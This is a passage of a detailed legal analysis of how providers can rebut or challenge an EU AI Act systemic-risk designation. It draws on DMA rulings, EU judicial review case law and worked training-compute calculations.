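The General Court rejected this at paragraphs 70 and 71. It held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard, so the company's arguments must be able to show "with a high degree of plausibility", though not with certainty, that there is reason to question the presumptions. The Commission had written at one point that ByteDance needed "convincing" evidence. The court said that it would have been wrong to demand conclusive evidence, but found that the Commission had not done so. It also accepted that a company need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps"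 to rebut a presumption, though this did not help ByteDance.

Arguments can be qualitative. Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission should consider only elements that "directly relate to the quantitative criteria", and ByteDance feared that this excluded qualitative evidence. The court held that both qualitative and numerical evidence are acceptable, but only if they bear directly on one of the presumptions.

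### Evidence that came too late

In court, ByteDance argued that TikTok had only 5 to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit. ByteDance had never given this figure to the Commission. At paragraph 234, the court held that a company cannot submit rebuttal arguments or evidence for the first time in court. The only exception is a response to a point of law or fact in the decision that the company could not comment on earlier.

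ByteDance cited competition and state aid judgments that allow companies to bring new evidence to court. The judges refused to follow those judgments because the legislature had designed the DMA for quick designations and set strict conditions for rebuttals.

This rule can also exclude data that the Commission already has. ByteDance had given the Commission a table of TikTok's competitors to show that TikTok was not an important gateway. In court, it used some of the same data in a new chart to show that its position was not entrenched. The court refused to consider the chart because the DMA's implementing rules require a company to say which criterion each argument concerns, and ByteDance had not used the table to dispute entrenchment.

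The EU courts would probably apply a similar cut-off under the AI Act, which also requires a provider to submit any arguments "with its notification". A provider could fairly reply that late evidence causes no disruption when the Commission has no deadline, and that the DMA's implementing rules don't bind it. But the court also reasoned that its role is to check how the Commission assessed the arguments it received, and that reasoning applies equally to AI models.

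The cut-off would be harder on AI developers in one respect. TikTok had been operating in the EU for almost five years when ByteDance notified the Commission, so the usage data existed. Under the July 2025 guidelines, an AI provider should estimate the training compute before the main training run begins, so its two-week notification period may start before there is a finished model to test. The provider would then have to base its rebuttal on forecasts and hope that the court lets it rely on results it submits later.

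### The appeal and Advocate General Biondi's opinion

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice in Case C-627/24 P. The Grand Chamber, the large formation of judges that hears important cases, held the hearing on 12 May 2026. According to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026), this was the first challenge to a gatekeeper designation to reach the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's official notice, *Hearing* (2026), described the question broadly, as whether the General Court had been right to uphold the designation, but much of the argument at the hearing was about a few words in Article 3(5).

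Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains ByteDance's argument that these words contain two tests. A company must demonstrate an exceptional case to escape designation altogether, but to obtain a market investigation it needs only arguments that are relevant to the presumption and supported by evidence, which need not be conclusive. ByteDance argued that the General Court had merged the two tests. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance complained that it had to prove TikTok was not dominant at all, when it should have needed only enough evidence to justify a deeper investigation.

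The Commission replied that there is one test and that the burden stays with the company throughout, including any investigation. It also said that the word "may" left it free to decide whether to investigate. The judges asked whether ByteDance's two tests would lead to different results in practice. The Wolters Kluwer commentary also doubts that they would, because the word "manifestly" already calls for unmistakably clear evidence. But it concedes that ByteDance had a point, since a company can hardly foresee in a single filing all the evidence it will need.

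In an opinion of 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi proposed that the court dismiss the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) checks the opinion point by point against the judgments it reviews and cites. Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard but rephrases it as requiring a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". However, Biondi calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" in setting the standard "unfortunate".

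If a company's arguments meet the standard, Biondi concludes that the Commission cannot reject them without a market investigation, even though the DMA provides only that it "may" open one. The opinion is stricter on evidence, requiring companies to submit all rebuttal material with the notification. The General Court's wording was slightly more generous. It excluded only what the company had not submitted "during the administrative procedure", which seems to allow documents sent after the notification but before the decision.

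The Court of Justice asked Biondi for an opinion on only two parts of ByteDance's first ground of appeal and the Commission's request to uphold the result for different reasons. Schrepel notes that three parts of ByteDance's case received no opinion.

Schrepel's main criticism is that the standard has almost no precedent. The phrase "high degree of plausibility" appears in only one of the 1,061 judgments Schrepel searched, the one under appeal, and Biondi cites no judgment for the competition-law rules on proving or rebutting dominance. In a competition case, the authority bears the burden of proof under the ordinary standard, the company can bring new evidence to the General Court, and the authority must analyse evidence that the conduct could not foreclose competitors. By Schrepel's account, the DMA as Biondi reads it reverses all of this. Schrepel blames the DMA's design and does not accuse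 Biondi of misreading the law.

The General Court has since used the phrase in a case brought by Meta, but only by citing *Bytedance*, so Schrepel is right that it has little basis in case law. The comparison with competition law is less persuasive because it depends on Schrepel's wider view that the DMA is competition law under another name, and the General Court had already held that the DMA follows its own rules on proof. Few people would call the AI Act competition law. Still, if the standard rests on the DMA's wording alone, an AI provider can argue that it should not apply to a law with different wording.

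No judgment on the appeal had appeared by 5 December 2026, so the General Court's ruling remains the authority. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, the standard will be final for the DMA. If it accepts the two-test argument, the result for AI is less clear, because ByteDance wanted easier access to a type of investigation that the AI Act does not provide for.

### Whether the AI Act's test is easier or harder

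The provider's best argument is that Article 52 does not contain the word "manifestly". The General Court relied on that word and on "exceptionally" when it set its high standard. If Biondi's doubts about "exceptionally" are right, the standard depends almost entirely on "manifestly". On this view, a provider under the AI Act only has to show that its model more likely than not presents no systemic risk. The AI Act also has no recital that limits the evidence to the numerical threshold, and the phrase "specific characteristics" is broad enough that it could cover a model's architecture, its training data, or the narrow range of inputs it accepts.

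The Commission would point out that a provider has more to prove under the AI Act than under the DMA. A company can get past the first stage under the DMA by casting serious doubt on a presumption, whereas an AI provider has to demonstrate that there are no systemic risks, and the Commission must reject its arguments if it does not. In other DMA cases, as ByteDance pointed out, the Commission has distinguished between arguments that manifestly call a presumption into question, which justify an investigation, and arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" show that a company is not a gatekeeper, which can end the matter at once. An AI rebuttal is closer to the second kind because it has to end the matter at once.

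AI providers get no market investigation and have to succeed in one filing, which probably matters more than the missing adverb. According to Wolters Kluwer, every company whose rebuttal reached a market investigation escaped designation for the service in question, including Microsoft for Bing, Edge and its advertising service, and Apple for iMessage. It mentions only one rebuttal that succeeded without an investigation, Samsung's for its browser.

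So the AI Act's test is harder overall, even if a court asks for somewhat less certainty. A provider can partly offset this by using Biondi's point about the word "may" to argue that, if a rebuttal raises serious doubts, the Commission should use its powers to request information and evaluate models before rejecting it. No court has ruled on this argument, and the provider should request these steps in writing with the notification.

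### Why Messenger failed and Edge succeeded

Meta notified the Commission on the same day as ByteDance and argued, among other things, that its messaging service Messenger was not an important gateway. The Commission rejected the argument without an investigation. In June 2026, the General Court reviewed Meta's evidence in *Meta Platforms v Commission*, Case T-1078/23, and found that the Commission had been right about it.

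Meta's main figure was Messenger's share of the traffic between businesses and consumers in the European Economic Area, which it put at 5% at most, since most businesses use telephone and email. The court accepted that such a comparison could be relevant. But Meta had calculated the share with a method from competition law and had not explained why it was suitable for rebutting a DMA presumption. Meta also offered businesses widely used tools for contacting people through Messenger, which undermined its argument. Messenger also had more than a million business users a year, against a threshold of 10,000.

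Meta also reported that 73% of people who use online messaging use more than one service. The figure covered only Germany in 2021, so the court held that it could not describe the whole EU. As in ByteDance's case, there were no data on how much people used each service. Meta then compared Messenger with email. In 2020, email carried 67 million conversations a day between businesses and consumers, while Messenger carried fewer than 5 million. The court considered the two services too different to compare, because email, unlike Messenger, lets people write to users of other providers.

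Meta claimed that only consumers can start a conversation with a business on Messenger. It relied on a document that it had not produced before going to court, which is normally too late under *Bytedance*.

Microsoft's browser Edge also exceeded the DMA's thresholds. In ByteDance's case, the General Court described Microsoft's evidence because ByteDance had asked for the same treatment as Microsoft. Microsoft had shown that Edge accounted for 5.8% of overall browser activity and was ten times smaller than Google's Chrome. Its search engine Bing had a 3.6% share and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. The judges replied that ByteDance had filed nothing comparable, and that a service half the size of Facebook was in a different position anyway.

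Microsoft also had evidence unrelated to size. Edge runs on Blink, the browser engine that Chrome also uses, which limits Microsoft's control over how the browser works. A serious objection was that Microsoft installs Edge on every Windows computer and promotes it there, but the Commission concluded that this was not enough to make Edge an important gateway. When Opera challenged the decision, the General Court upheld the Commission on all these points, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

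The difference lay largely in how directly each company's evidence addressed the legal question. An important gateway is one through which many businesses reach many users, and Microsoft compared Edge with other browsers on that basis. Meta compared Messenger with telephone calls and email, and its only evidence comparing it with other messaging services was a German survey. Microsoft also had an easier case, because Edge was small beside the leading browser and the market investigation gave the company months to develop its argument.

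Opera lost because the judges held that the Commission had made no error in accepting Microsoft's rebuttal. They might have upheld a rejection too, so the ruling does not show that the Commission had to accept the rebuttal.

For an AI provider, Edge is still the better example to follow. High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, so evidence that a model is far behind them is directly relevant. Nobody knows how large the gap must be. Edge avoided designation at a tenth of the leader's size, while TikTok did not at half, but ratios of benchmark scores can't be read like ratios of user numbers. A model with half the leader's score on a hard test may be nearly useless at the task or only a few months behind.

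### The duties while the Commission decides

The Commission's position is that the Article 55 duties apply even while a rebuttal is pending. This is stricter than the DMA, which imposes no gatekeeper obligations until the Commission has designated a company and then gives it six months to comply. Meta, for example, was designated on 5 September 2023 and had until 7 March 2024 to comply.

The Commission is probably right that systemic-risk status begins before it rules on the provider's arguments, because the status is automatic under Article 51(1) and nothing in Article 52 suspends it. A provider could argue that the status begins only when the Commission rejects those arguments, since Article 52(3) provides that the model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk at that point. With large fines at stake, however, a provider should comply while it waits. It can state in the notification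 that it does so without accepting the classification.

### What to file

The July 2025 guidelines ask for benchmark results, achieved or forecast, and for technical details that let experts judge what the model will be able to do. The guidelines and the DMA cases suggest that a rebuttal should contain the following.

1. An estimate of the training compute, with the method and assumptions. The guidelines allow a provider to work from its hardware use or from the model's architecture, and they accept an estimate that it believes to be within 30% of the true figure. The provider should say how far the estimate is above the threshold, since large excesses counted against both TikTok and Messenger.

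2. A comparison with the most advanced models available, on the same tests and under the same conditions. It should include the tests on which the model does well, because the Commission will find them. The provider should explain why each test is a good measure of high-impact capabilities, which is the step that Meta left out.

3. Forecasts, if the model is still in training. These need the results from smaller models on which they rest, a margin of error and a date by which real results will follow. The provider should then send those results before the Commission decides, even though Biondi's reading of the DMA would exclude them.

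4. The model's technical characteristics, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, kinds of input and output, context length (how much text it can process at once) and expected use of tools. A bare list is of little use. The provider has to explain how each feature limits what the model can do, just as Microsoft could explain what its dependence on Blink meant for its control over Edge.

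5. A separate part on risk, which takes the main systemic risks one by one and explains why this model does not present them. Safeguards do not belong here, because in the Commission's view they do not remove a model's systemic risk.

6. Figures on reach, for the whole EU and for a recent period. Low reach will rarely be enough by itself, because the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers models with serious foreseeable effects on matters such as health and safety. It can still support the other arguments.

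7. An explanation of any public statements that point the other way. The Commission used Meta's marketing and its communications to investors as evidence that Messenger was a service separate from Facebook. A developer that announces a "frontier" model in the same month as it files a rebuttal should expect to read the announcement in the decision.

8. The underlying data and documents themselves, with a note of which part of the legal test each one supports. If the same table supports two arguments, the provider should cite it under both, as ByteDance failed to do.

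9. A written request to see the Commission's preliminary view and reply to it. ByteDance received one 23 days after it notified and answered within a week. If an AI provider receives none, its request will help it to show that it had no chance to comment on a point in the decision, which is the one situation in which *Bytedance* allows new evidence in court.

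## How closely EU judges examine technical judgments

When a provider challenges the Commission's decision to designate its model or reject its rebuttal, the judges decide questions of law without deferring to the Commission. These include what a term in the AI Act means, whether the Commission had the power to act, and whether it followed the right procedure. The judges also check whether the facts in the decision are true. They are much more cautious about complex technical assessments, such as whether a model's test results show that it could help someone build a weapon. For these, they look for a manifest error of assessment, and don't annul a decision merely because they would have reached a different conclusion.

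The test for a manifest error is usually whether the applicant's evidence makes the authority's finding implausible. The word "manifest" is slightly misleading, because the error does not have to be obvious at first sight and exposing it can take a long scientific argument.

The standard of review, which governs how closely a court examines the Commission's assessment, is easily confused with the standard of proof, which governs how strong a company's evidence must be. ByteDance disputed the standard of proof when it complained that the Commission had demanded "convincing" evidence. The standard of review applied when the General Court examined the Commission's reading of ByteDance's user figures. The required standard of proof is a question of law, so the court decided it without deferring to the Commission. An AI provider could therefore win by showing that the Commission had rejected its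 rebuttal under too strict a standard of proof, without proving any technical error.

### How the test developed

Much of the law on technical assessments comes from *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (Case C-269/90, 1991), a customs dispute decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Such instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. German customs first let the microscope in duty-free, then demanded DM 31,110, and the Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent. The German court hearing the case doubted that judges should limit their review of such comparisons to manifest errors and misuse of power.

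The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion in complex technical evaluations. But it held that this discretion makes procedural guarantees even more important, above all the duty to examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially. The Commission admitted that it had always followed its expert group's opinions because it had no other information about the instruments. But nothing showed that the group's members knew enough about the university's fields of research or had consulted anyone who did. The court declared the decision invalid for this reason, and because of failings in the hearing and the statement of reasons, without deciding whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

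An AI provider could use the same argument against a designation that relied on an alert from the scientific panel. If the alert concerned biological weapons, for example, the provider could ask which of the experts behind it knew virology.

The limits of review are clearer in *Upjohn Ltd v The Licensing Authority established by the Medicines Act 1968* (Case C-120/97), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 1999. Upjohn made Triazolam, a sleeping pill sold as Halcion. In 1991 the British medicines regulator learned from a newspaper that a woman had killed her mother while under the drug's influence. It suspended the drug's authorisations and revoked them in 1993, although a European expert committee had opposed a complete withdrawal. Even the people the regulator had appointed to hear Upjohn's case concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

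Upjohn wanted the English courts to decide afresh whether the revocation was correct, but the Court of Justice held that EU law did not require this. When an EU authority makes complex assessments, the EU courts carry out only a limited review and do not substitute their own assessment of the facts, so national courts need not do more. National courts also didn't have to consider scientific evidence that emerged after the decision, since the company could apply for a new authorisation. Similarly, if an AI model falls behind the frontier after its designation, the provider may be able to use that evidence to support a request for reassessment, but it won't show that the original decision was wrong when the Commission took it.

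EU judges do not limit their review of a decision simply because it concerns a technical product. CMS Law-Now's *ECJ Menarini judgement* (2002) describes a dispute over whether a medicine's packaging could mention a local representative, whom patients might confuse with the company responsible for the product. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) contrasted this question with complex medical assessments and held the Commission's decision unlawful.

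In September 2002 the same court decided *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, Case T-13/99. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council had withdrawn its authorisation because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to humans. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer argued that the Council had banned the product over an unproven danger.

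The court upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a risk before science has fully established it. But the court held that an authority cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, and that it must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If it departs from its experts' opinion, as the Council had done, it must explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific quality. Judges are even less inclined to interfere with decisions about how much risk society should accept, which are political.

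*Commission v Tetra Laval* (Case C-12/03 P, 2005) is more useful to companies. Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for those machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had replaced its assessment with their own.

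The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held at paragraph 39 that the Commission's discretion in economic matters does not prevent judges from reviewing how it interprets economic data. They must check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and can support the Commission's conclusions. The court considered this review especially necessary for predictions, where a long chain of cause and effect may separate the evidence from the feared result. For example, the Commission had forecast strong growth in the use of plastic bottles for products such as milk and juice, on evidence that the lower court found weak.

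A finding that a model might contribute to a major accident is also a prediction, and it usually depends on a longer chain of events than the prediction in *Tetra Laval*. The model must have the capability, someone must misuse it or lose control of it, existing defences must fail, and serious harm must follow. A provider can ask what evidence the Commission has for each step.

*Intensity of Judicial Review of the European Central Banks's Supervisory Decisions* (2019) describes EU judges as having become less deferential over the years while formally keeping to "marginal" review, and *Tetra Laval* fits that trend. But the Court of Justice has also corrected judges whose review went too far, notably in *ECB v Credit lyonnais* (2023), Case C-389/21 P.

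French banks have to transfer deposits from certain regulated savings accounts to a public fund. Crédit lyonnais asked the European Central Bank (ECB) for permission to exclude the resulting claims on the fund from the bank's leverage ratio, which compares its capital with its total exposures. The ECB let it exclude only 66% of them. The ECB reasoned that savers might withdraw their money in large numbers in a crisis, and Crédit lyonnais would have to pay them before the fund paid it back. The bank might then have to sell other assets quickly and at a loss.

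The General Court annulled the refusal. It considered mass withdrawals unlikely, since the French state guaranteed the accounts and savers saw them as a safe place for money in a crisis. On appeal, the Court of Justice found that the ECB had taken the same features into account and concluded that they did not remove the risk altogether. The General Court had weighed them differently without showing that the ECB's view was manifestly wrong, and so exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice then decided the case itself and upheld the refusal, as its press release *The Court confirms the ECB's refusal to exclude for the purposes of* (2023) announced.

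The judgment repeats the *Tetra Laval* test, so the Court of Justice evidently sees no conflict between the two cases. Judges can examine the evidence in detail. But if the evidence is sound and complete and can support the authority's conclusion, the authority decides how much weight to give each part. An AI provider will therefore gain little by arguing that the Commission gave too much weight to a model's coding ability and too little to its poor results in biology, if the decision discusses both.

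### The titanium dioxide litigation

The closest scientific analogy to an AI designation is the dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. A committee of experts assessed whether the pigment was hazardous, and the Commission adopted the committee's conclusion. Several groups of manufacturers, importers and users sued because they thought the committee had misread the most important test. The General Court of the European Union decided all their actions together in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), Joined Cases T-279/20 and T-288/20 and Case T-283/20.

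In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a substance presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. The Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted the committee's classification for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres.

The committee had relied mainly on the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide. According to DLA Piper's *EU court annuls regulation on titanium dioxide*, the companies pointed out that the French agency itself had considered the study unreliable because of the rats it used and its single, excessive dose.

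The excessive dose mattered because lungs can clear only a limited amount of dust. If they take in too much, particles build up, the lungs become inflamed, and tumours may follow. Such tumours may be due more to the overload than to titanium dioxide itself. To check whether the rats' lungs had been overloaded, the committee used the Morrow calculation, which depends on the volume the particles occupy.

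The space the particles take up is their mass divided by their density. The committee used the density of single particles. But very small titanium dioxide particles tend to stick together in clumps, which are less dense than single particles and take up more space for the same mass. If the clumps were half as dense, for example, they would fill twice as much of the lung. By using the higher density, the committee could have underestimated the overload and accepted a study that it should have treated with more caution.

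The General Court found that this was a manifest error. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the committee had not considered the characteristics of the tested particles, their tendency to clump, or the lower density of the clumps, so its finding that the overload was acceptable was implausible. The Commission made the same error by adopting the committee's conclusion, and the court annulled the classification.

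The General Court's second reason was that the cancer hazard from titanium dioxide was not intrinsic. Under the EU's rules, a substance counts as carcinogenic only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which the judges read as a property that the substance has in and of itself. The hazard from titanium dioxide arose only from particles of a certain size and form, in quantities large enough to overload the lungs.

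France and the Commission appealed. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) compares the judgment on appeal with the earlier opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta, who had sided with the Commission. Ćapeta wrote that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta thought that the committee had known about the clumping and chosen the standard density anyway, and that the General Court had annulled the classification because it disagreed with that choice. Ćapeta accepted that the committee had not clearly explained its choice, but did not think this proved that it had ignored anything. In Ćapeta's view, the court could still have annulled the classification if the choice had been "scientifically impossible".

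On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P. It agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment.

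But the committee had to show that it had taken all the relevant factors into account, and the Court of Justice found no evidence in the committee's opinion that it had properly considered the clumping when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty about the clumps did not excuse that failure. The Court of Justice therefore upheld the annulment, but on a narrower ground than the General Court's. It did not examine the General Court's second reason, so it left open what an "intrinsic property" is.

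The law firm Mayer Brown (2025), which represented the titanium dioxide industry, called the result a landmark victory. The consumer group foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* called it contradictory, because the Court of Justice criticised the General Court for questioning the science but upheld the annulment anyway. The two findings are compatible in principle, since a judge can find that a committee overlooked something without knowing what it would have concluded otherwise. In practice, finding an oversight is hard to separate from judging the science. To fault the committee for not considering the clumping, the judges first had to accept that clumping affects the calculation, which is itself a scientific judgment. That judgment was easy because nobody seriously disputed that the particles clump or that clumps take up more space.

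An AI provider therefore needs to show a similar omission in the Commission's decision. It should be able to point to a fact that experts on both sides accept, such as test questions having leaked into the training data, and explain in a few steps why that fact could change the result. It should also raise the point in its rebuttal. If the decision then fails to address it, the provider can argue as the titanium dioxide companies did. If the Commission considers the point and rejects it for a defensible reason, the case looks more like *Crédit lyonnais*, and the provider will probably lose.

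Regulators do win such cases. Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA's decision identifying melamine* reports that in July 2025, three weeks before the titanium dioxide judgment, the General Court upheld the chemicals agency's decision to identify melamine as a substance of very high concern. Several companies had disputed the agency's assessment of melamine's intrinsic properties, but the court found no manifest error in it.

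### What the judges would review in a systemic-risk finding

The meaning of "systemic risk" is a question of law, so the court would decide it without being bound by the Commission's guidelines. Under the Act's definition, the risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A provider could argue that this excludes dangers that much weaker models also pose. It could also argue that a capability does not belong to the model if it appears only after another company connects the model to special tools. The companies made a similar argument about titanium dioxide, claiming that the hazard did not belong to the substance itself. Annex XIII weakens the provider's second argument because it expressly lets the Commission consider the tools a model can use.

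The phrase "most advanced" also needs interpreting. If it covers models that laboratories have built but not released, the frontier is further ahead, and a provider can more easily show that its model is behind it. Providers should look hard for legal questions like this one, because judges do not defer to the Commission on them.

The compute figure mostly raises questions of fact and law. The court can check records to see which processors a provider used and for how long, and it can decide as a question of law which operations count towards the total. Only the choice between reasonable estimation methods requires a technical assessment, and this choice will rarely matter unless the estimate is close to 10^25.

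The judges can also check whether a test score is accurate, whether the testers used the right version of the model, and whether the Commission copied the number correctly. In Meta's case, the General Court similarly looked at how people used Messenger to decide whether it was a service separate from Facebook. Most users reached Messenger through its own mobile app, which they had to download and open separately, and the court held that the Commission was fully entitled to rely on this. Whether a test measures a capability well is a harder question that requires technical judgment, so the review is limited, but under *Tetra Laval* the judges can still ask whether the test is reliable and whether other results contradict it.

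The Commission has the most freedom when it infers risk from the score. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions in a virology test correctly, and the Commission concludes that the model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. The court would ask whether the Commission had considered the relevant evidence, such as how well novices do with a search engine alone, and whether the score was capable of supporting the conclusion. It would not decide for itself how much help the model could give.

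Under Article 52(3), the Commission "shall" reject a rebuttal that fails the test, whereas the ECB was free to refuse Crédit lyonnais an exclusion even if the bank met all the conditions. A provider could argue with some force that the Commission therefore has no policy choice to make. But the Commission had no such choice about the microscope either, and the Court of Justice still allowed it discretion in comparing the two instruments. On the Annex XIII path, the Commission can choose both whether to designate a model and how to weigh the criteria.

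### How much deference the Commission should get

The best reason for deference is that judges are badly placed to compare AI models. The AI Office has technical staff and advice from the scientific panel, and it can compare confidential information from every major provider. The General Court would see evidence about one model, presented by a party with a strong interest in making it look harmless. If the court annulled a finding because it preferred that party's experts, judges would in effect be deciding what counts as a frontier model for the whole industry.

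Uncertainty can also favour the Commission. If a regulator had to wait for proof that a model could cause a disaster, the disaster might happen first. Under *Pfizer*, authorities may act before they have such proof when public health is at stake, and the Commission would argue that the same reasoning covers many systemic risks. The AI Act's articles do not name the precautionary principle, but the compute presumption is precautionary in effect.

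Even under this principle, the Commission needs a scientific assessment, and under *Pfizer* a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. This could matter if the Commission based a designation on scenarios in which a model escapes human control, without test results or incidents to support them. The risk of offensive hacking would be much harder to dismiss as hypothetical after the incidents that Euronews reported in October 2026.

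The main argument against deference is that the science of measuring AI capabilities is young. The chemists in the titanium dioxide case disagreed about which density to use, but they had an established way of calculating lung overload. AI evaluators often disagree about whether a test measures the capability it is named after. A court that defers to experts assumes they have methods it can trust, and for some capabilities they may not have them yet. But judges have no better methods, so the sensible response is to require the Commission to disclose and explain its uncertainty, which the titanium dioxide judgment already allows the court to do.

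Providers can also argue that the duties and possible fines are heavy, and that Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a court. In *Chalkor v Commission*, Case C-386/10 P, a 2011 judgment about a copper tube cartel, the Court of Justice held that judges cannot rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. But it also held that the existing system of review satisfies Article 47. *Chalkor* also concerned a fine, whereas a designation is not a penalty, so a provider is unlikely to persuade the court that the Charter requires it to make its own assessment of a model's capabilities.

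A court would most likely apply the usual limited review, but strictly. Kila thinks that Ćapeta's test of scientific impossibility would have made judicial review largely ineffective, and the Court of Justice decided the titanium dioxide case without adopting it. The judges are also likely to expect more from the Commission when it designates a model under Annex XIII than when it rejects a rebuttal, because it must then support its finding without relying on a presumption.

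### Unlimited jurisdiction over fines

The judges have much more freedom when a provider challenges a fine. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives the court "unlimited jurisdiction", which means it can set the amount it considers right. It does not need to find a manifest error first, and it can consider circumstances that the Commission did not.

A provider with a worldwide turnover of EUR 2 billion can be fined up to EUR 60 million. If the Commission fines it EUR 40 million for failing to carry out proper evaluations, the court can uphold the finding of a breach and still reduce the fine to EUR 10 million, for example because the provider made an honest attempt when there was no agreed way to test for the risk. The court can also increase a fine, but this is rare. In 2007 the Court of First Instance slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF in a case about a cartel in an animal feed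 additive.

This power covers only the amount of the fine. In *Galp Energía España v Commission*, Case C-603/13 P, the Court of Justice held in 2016 that judges cannot use it to change the findings on which the infringement rests. The court would therefore apply its ordinary review to whether the provider breached Article 55, with limited review of the technical parts. It also could not use its power over the fine to annul a designation that the provider had failed to challenge in time.

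A provider in that position may be able to use doubts about its model's status only to contest the amount of the fine. It could argue that the breach was less serious because its model was a borderline case. The argument would be more convincing if the provider had told the AI Office about its doubts and complied with most of the duties in the meantime. A provider that had decided for itself that the status was wrong and ignored Article 55 could expect much less sympathy.

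## Contesting the evidence of a model's capabilities

Most of the evidence about a model's status will be training records and test results, which the two sides will often have reasonable grounds to interpret differently. No EU court has ruled on such evidence, so any prediction of how judges would treat it is an inference from the AI Act, the Commission's guidelines and cases on other subjects.

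### Counting the training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the first stage, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. They can leave out compute spent on testing the model, on failed experiments whose results they discarded, and on training auxiliary models, such as those that grade the main model's answers.

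The rules also favour distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count, so a distilled model can stay well under 10^25 operations and still have much of a frontier model's ability. The Commission could then designate it only under Annex XIII.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token, and suppose its provider trains it on 16 trillion tokens. The formula in the guidelines gives:

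6 × (1.0 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.6 × 10^13 tokens) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations

That is 4% below the threshold, so the provider might conclude that it need not notify the Commission, but synthetic data could put the total above the threshold. If another model of the same size wrote 300 billion of those tokens, and the provider kept only a tenth of its output, that model produced 3 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter instead of the six used in training, because the model runs only forwards and skips the learning step. The extra compute is 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25.

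Counting only the tokens that the provider kept would give a total of 9.66 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, but the guidelines expressly include discarded data. They also exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, so the provider might publish the dataset and return to its original figure. The Commission could object that the data were private during training and that recital 111 contains no such exemption. The provider would reply that EU courts usually hold the Commission to its own guidelines unless it gives good reasons for departing from them.

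Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, perform about 9.6 × 10^24 operations if they run for 28 days at 40% of that peak, and about 1.08 × 10^25 at 45%. The provider should be able to find the right percentage in its logs, although the logged figure may include calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, which don't count.

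The guidelines allow a 30% error margin in estimates of training compute, so a model estimated at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.25 × 10^25. The margin does not raise the legal threshold, so if the records later show 1.1 × 10^25, the presumption applies. The margin then mainly helps a provider that estimated honestly to resist a fine for notifying late.

Training after release could cause a harder dispute. If the provider in the example used no synthetic data but later improved the model with another 5 × 10^23 operations of training, the model would cross the threshold months after going on sale. The European Commission expects providers to monitor the total throughout a model's life. But recital 111 describes the relevant activities as those meant to enhance the model "prior to deployment", and a provider could argue that later training doesn't count. The Commission could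 answer that the recital only gives examples and that every updated version is itself deployed. The Commission would probably win, because otherwise a provider could stay under the threshold by releasing a half-trained model and finishing its training afterwards.

A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. If it doesn't, and the original has systemic risk, the company becomes a provider once its modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose the modification used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the original used 2 × 10^25. A third of the original's actual compute is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company would not count as a provider if it could prove the original figure, which the original developer treats as a trade secret.

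### Estimates from outside

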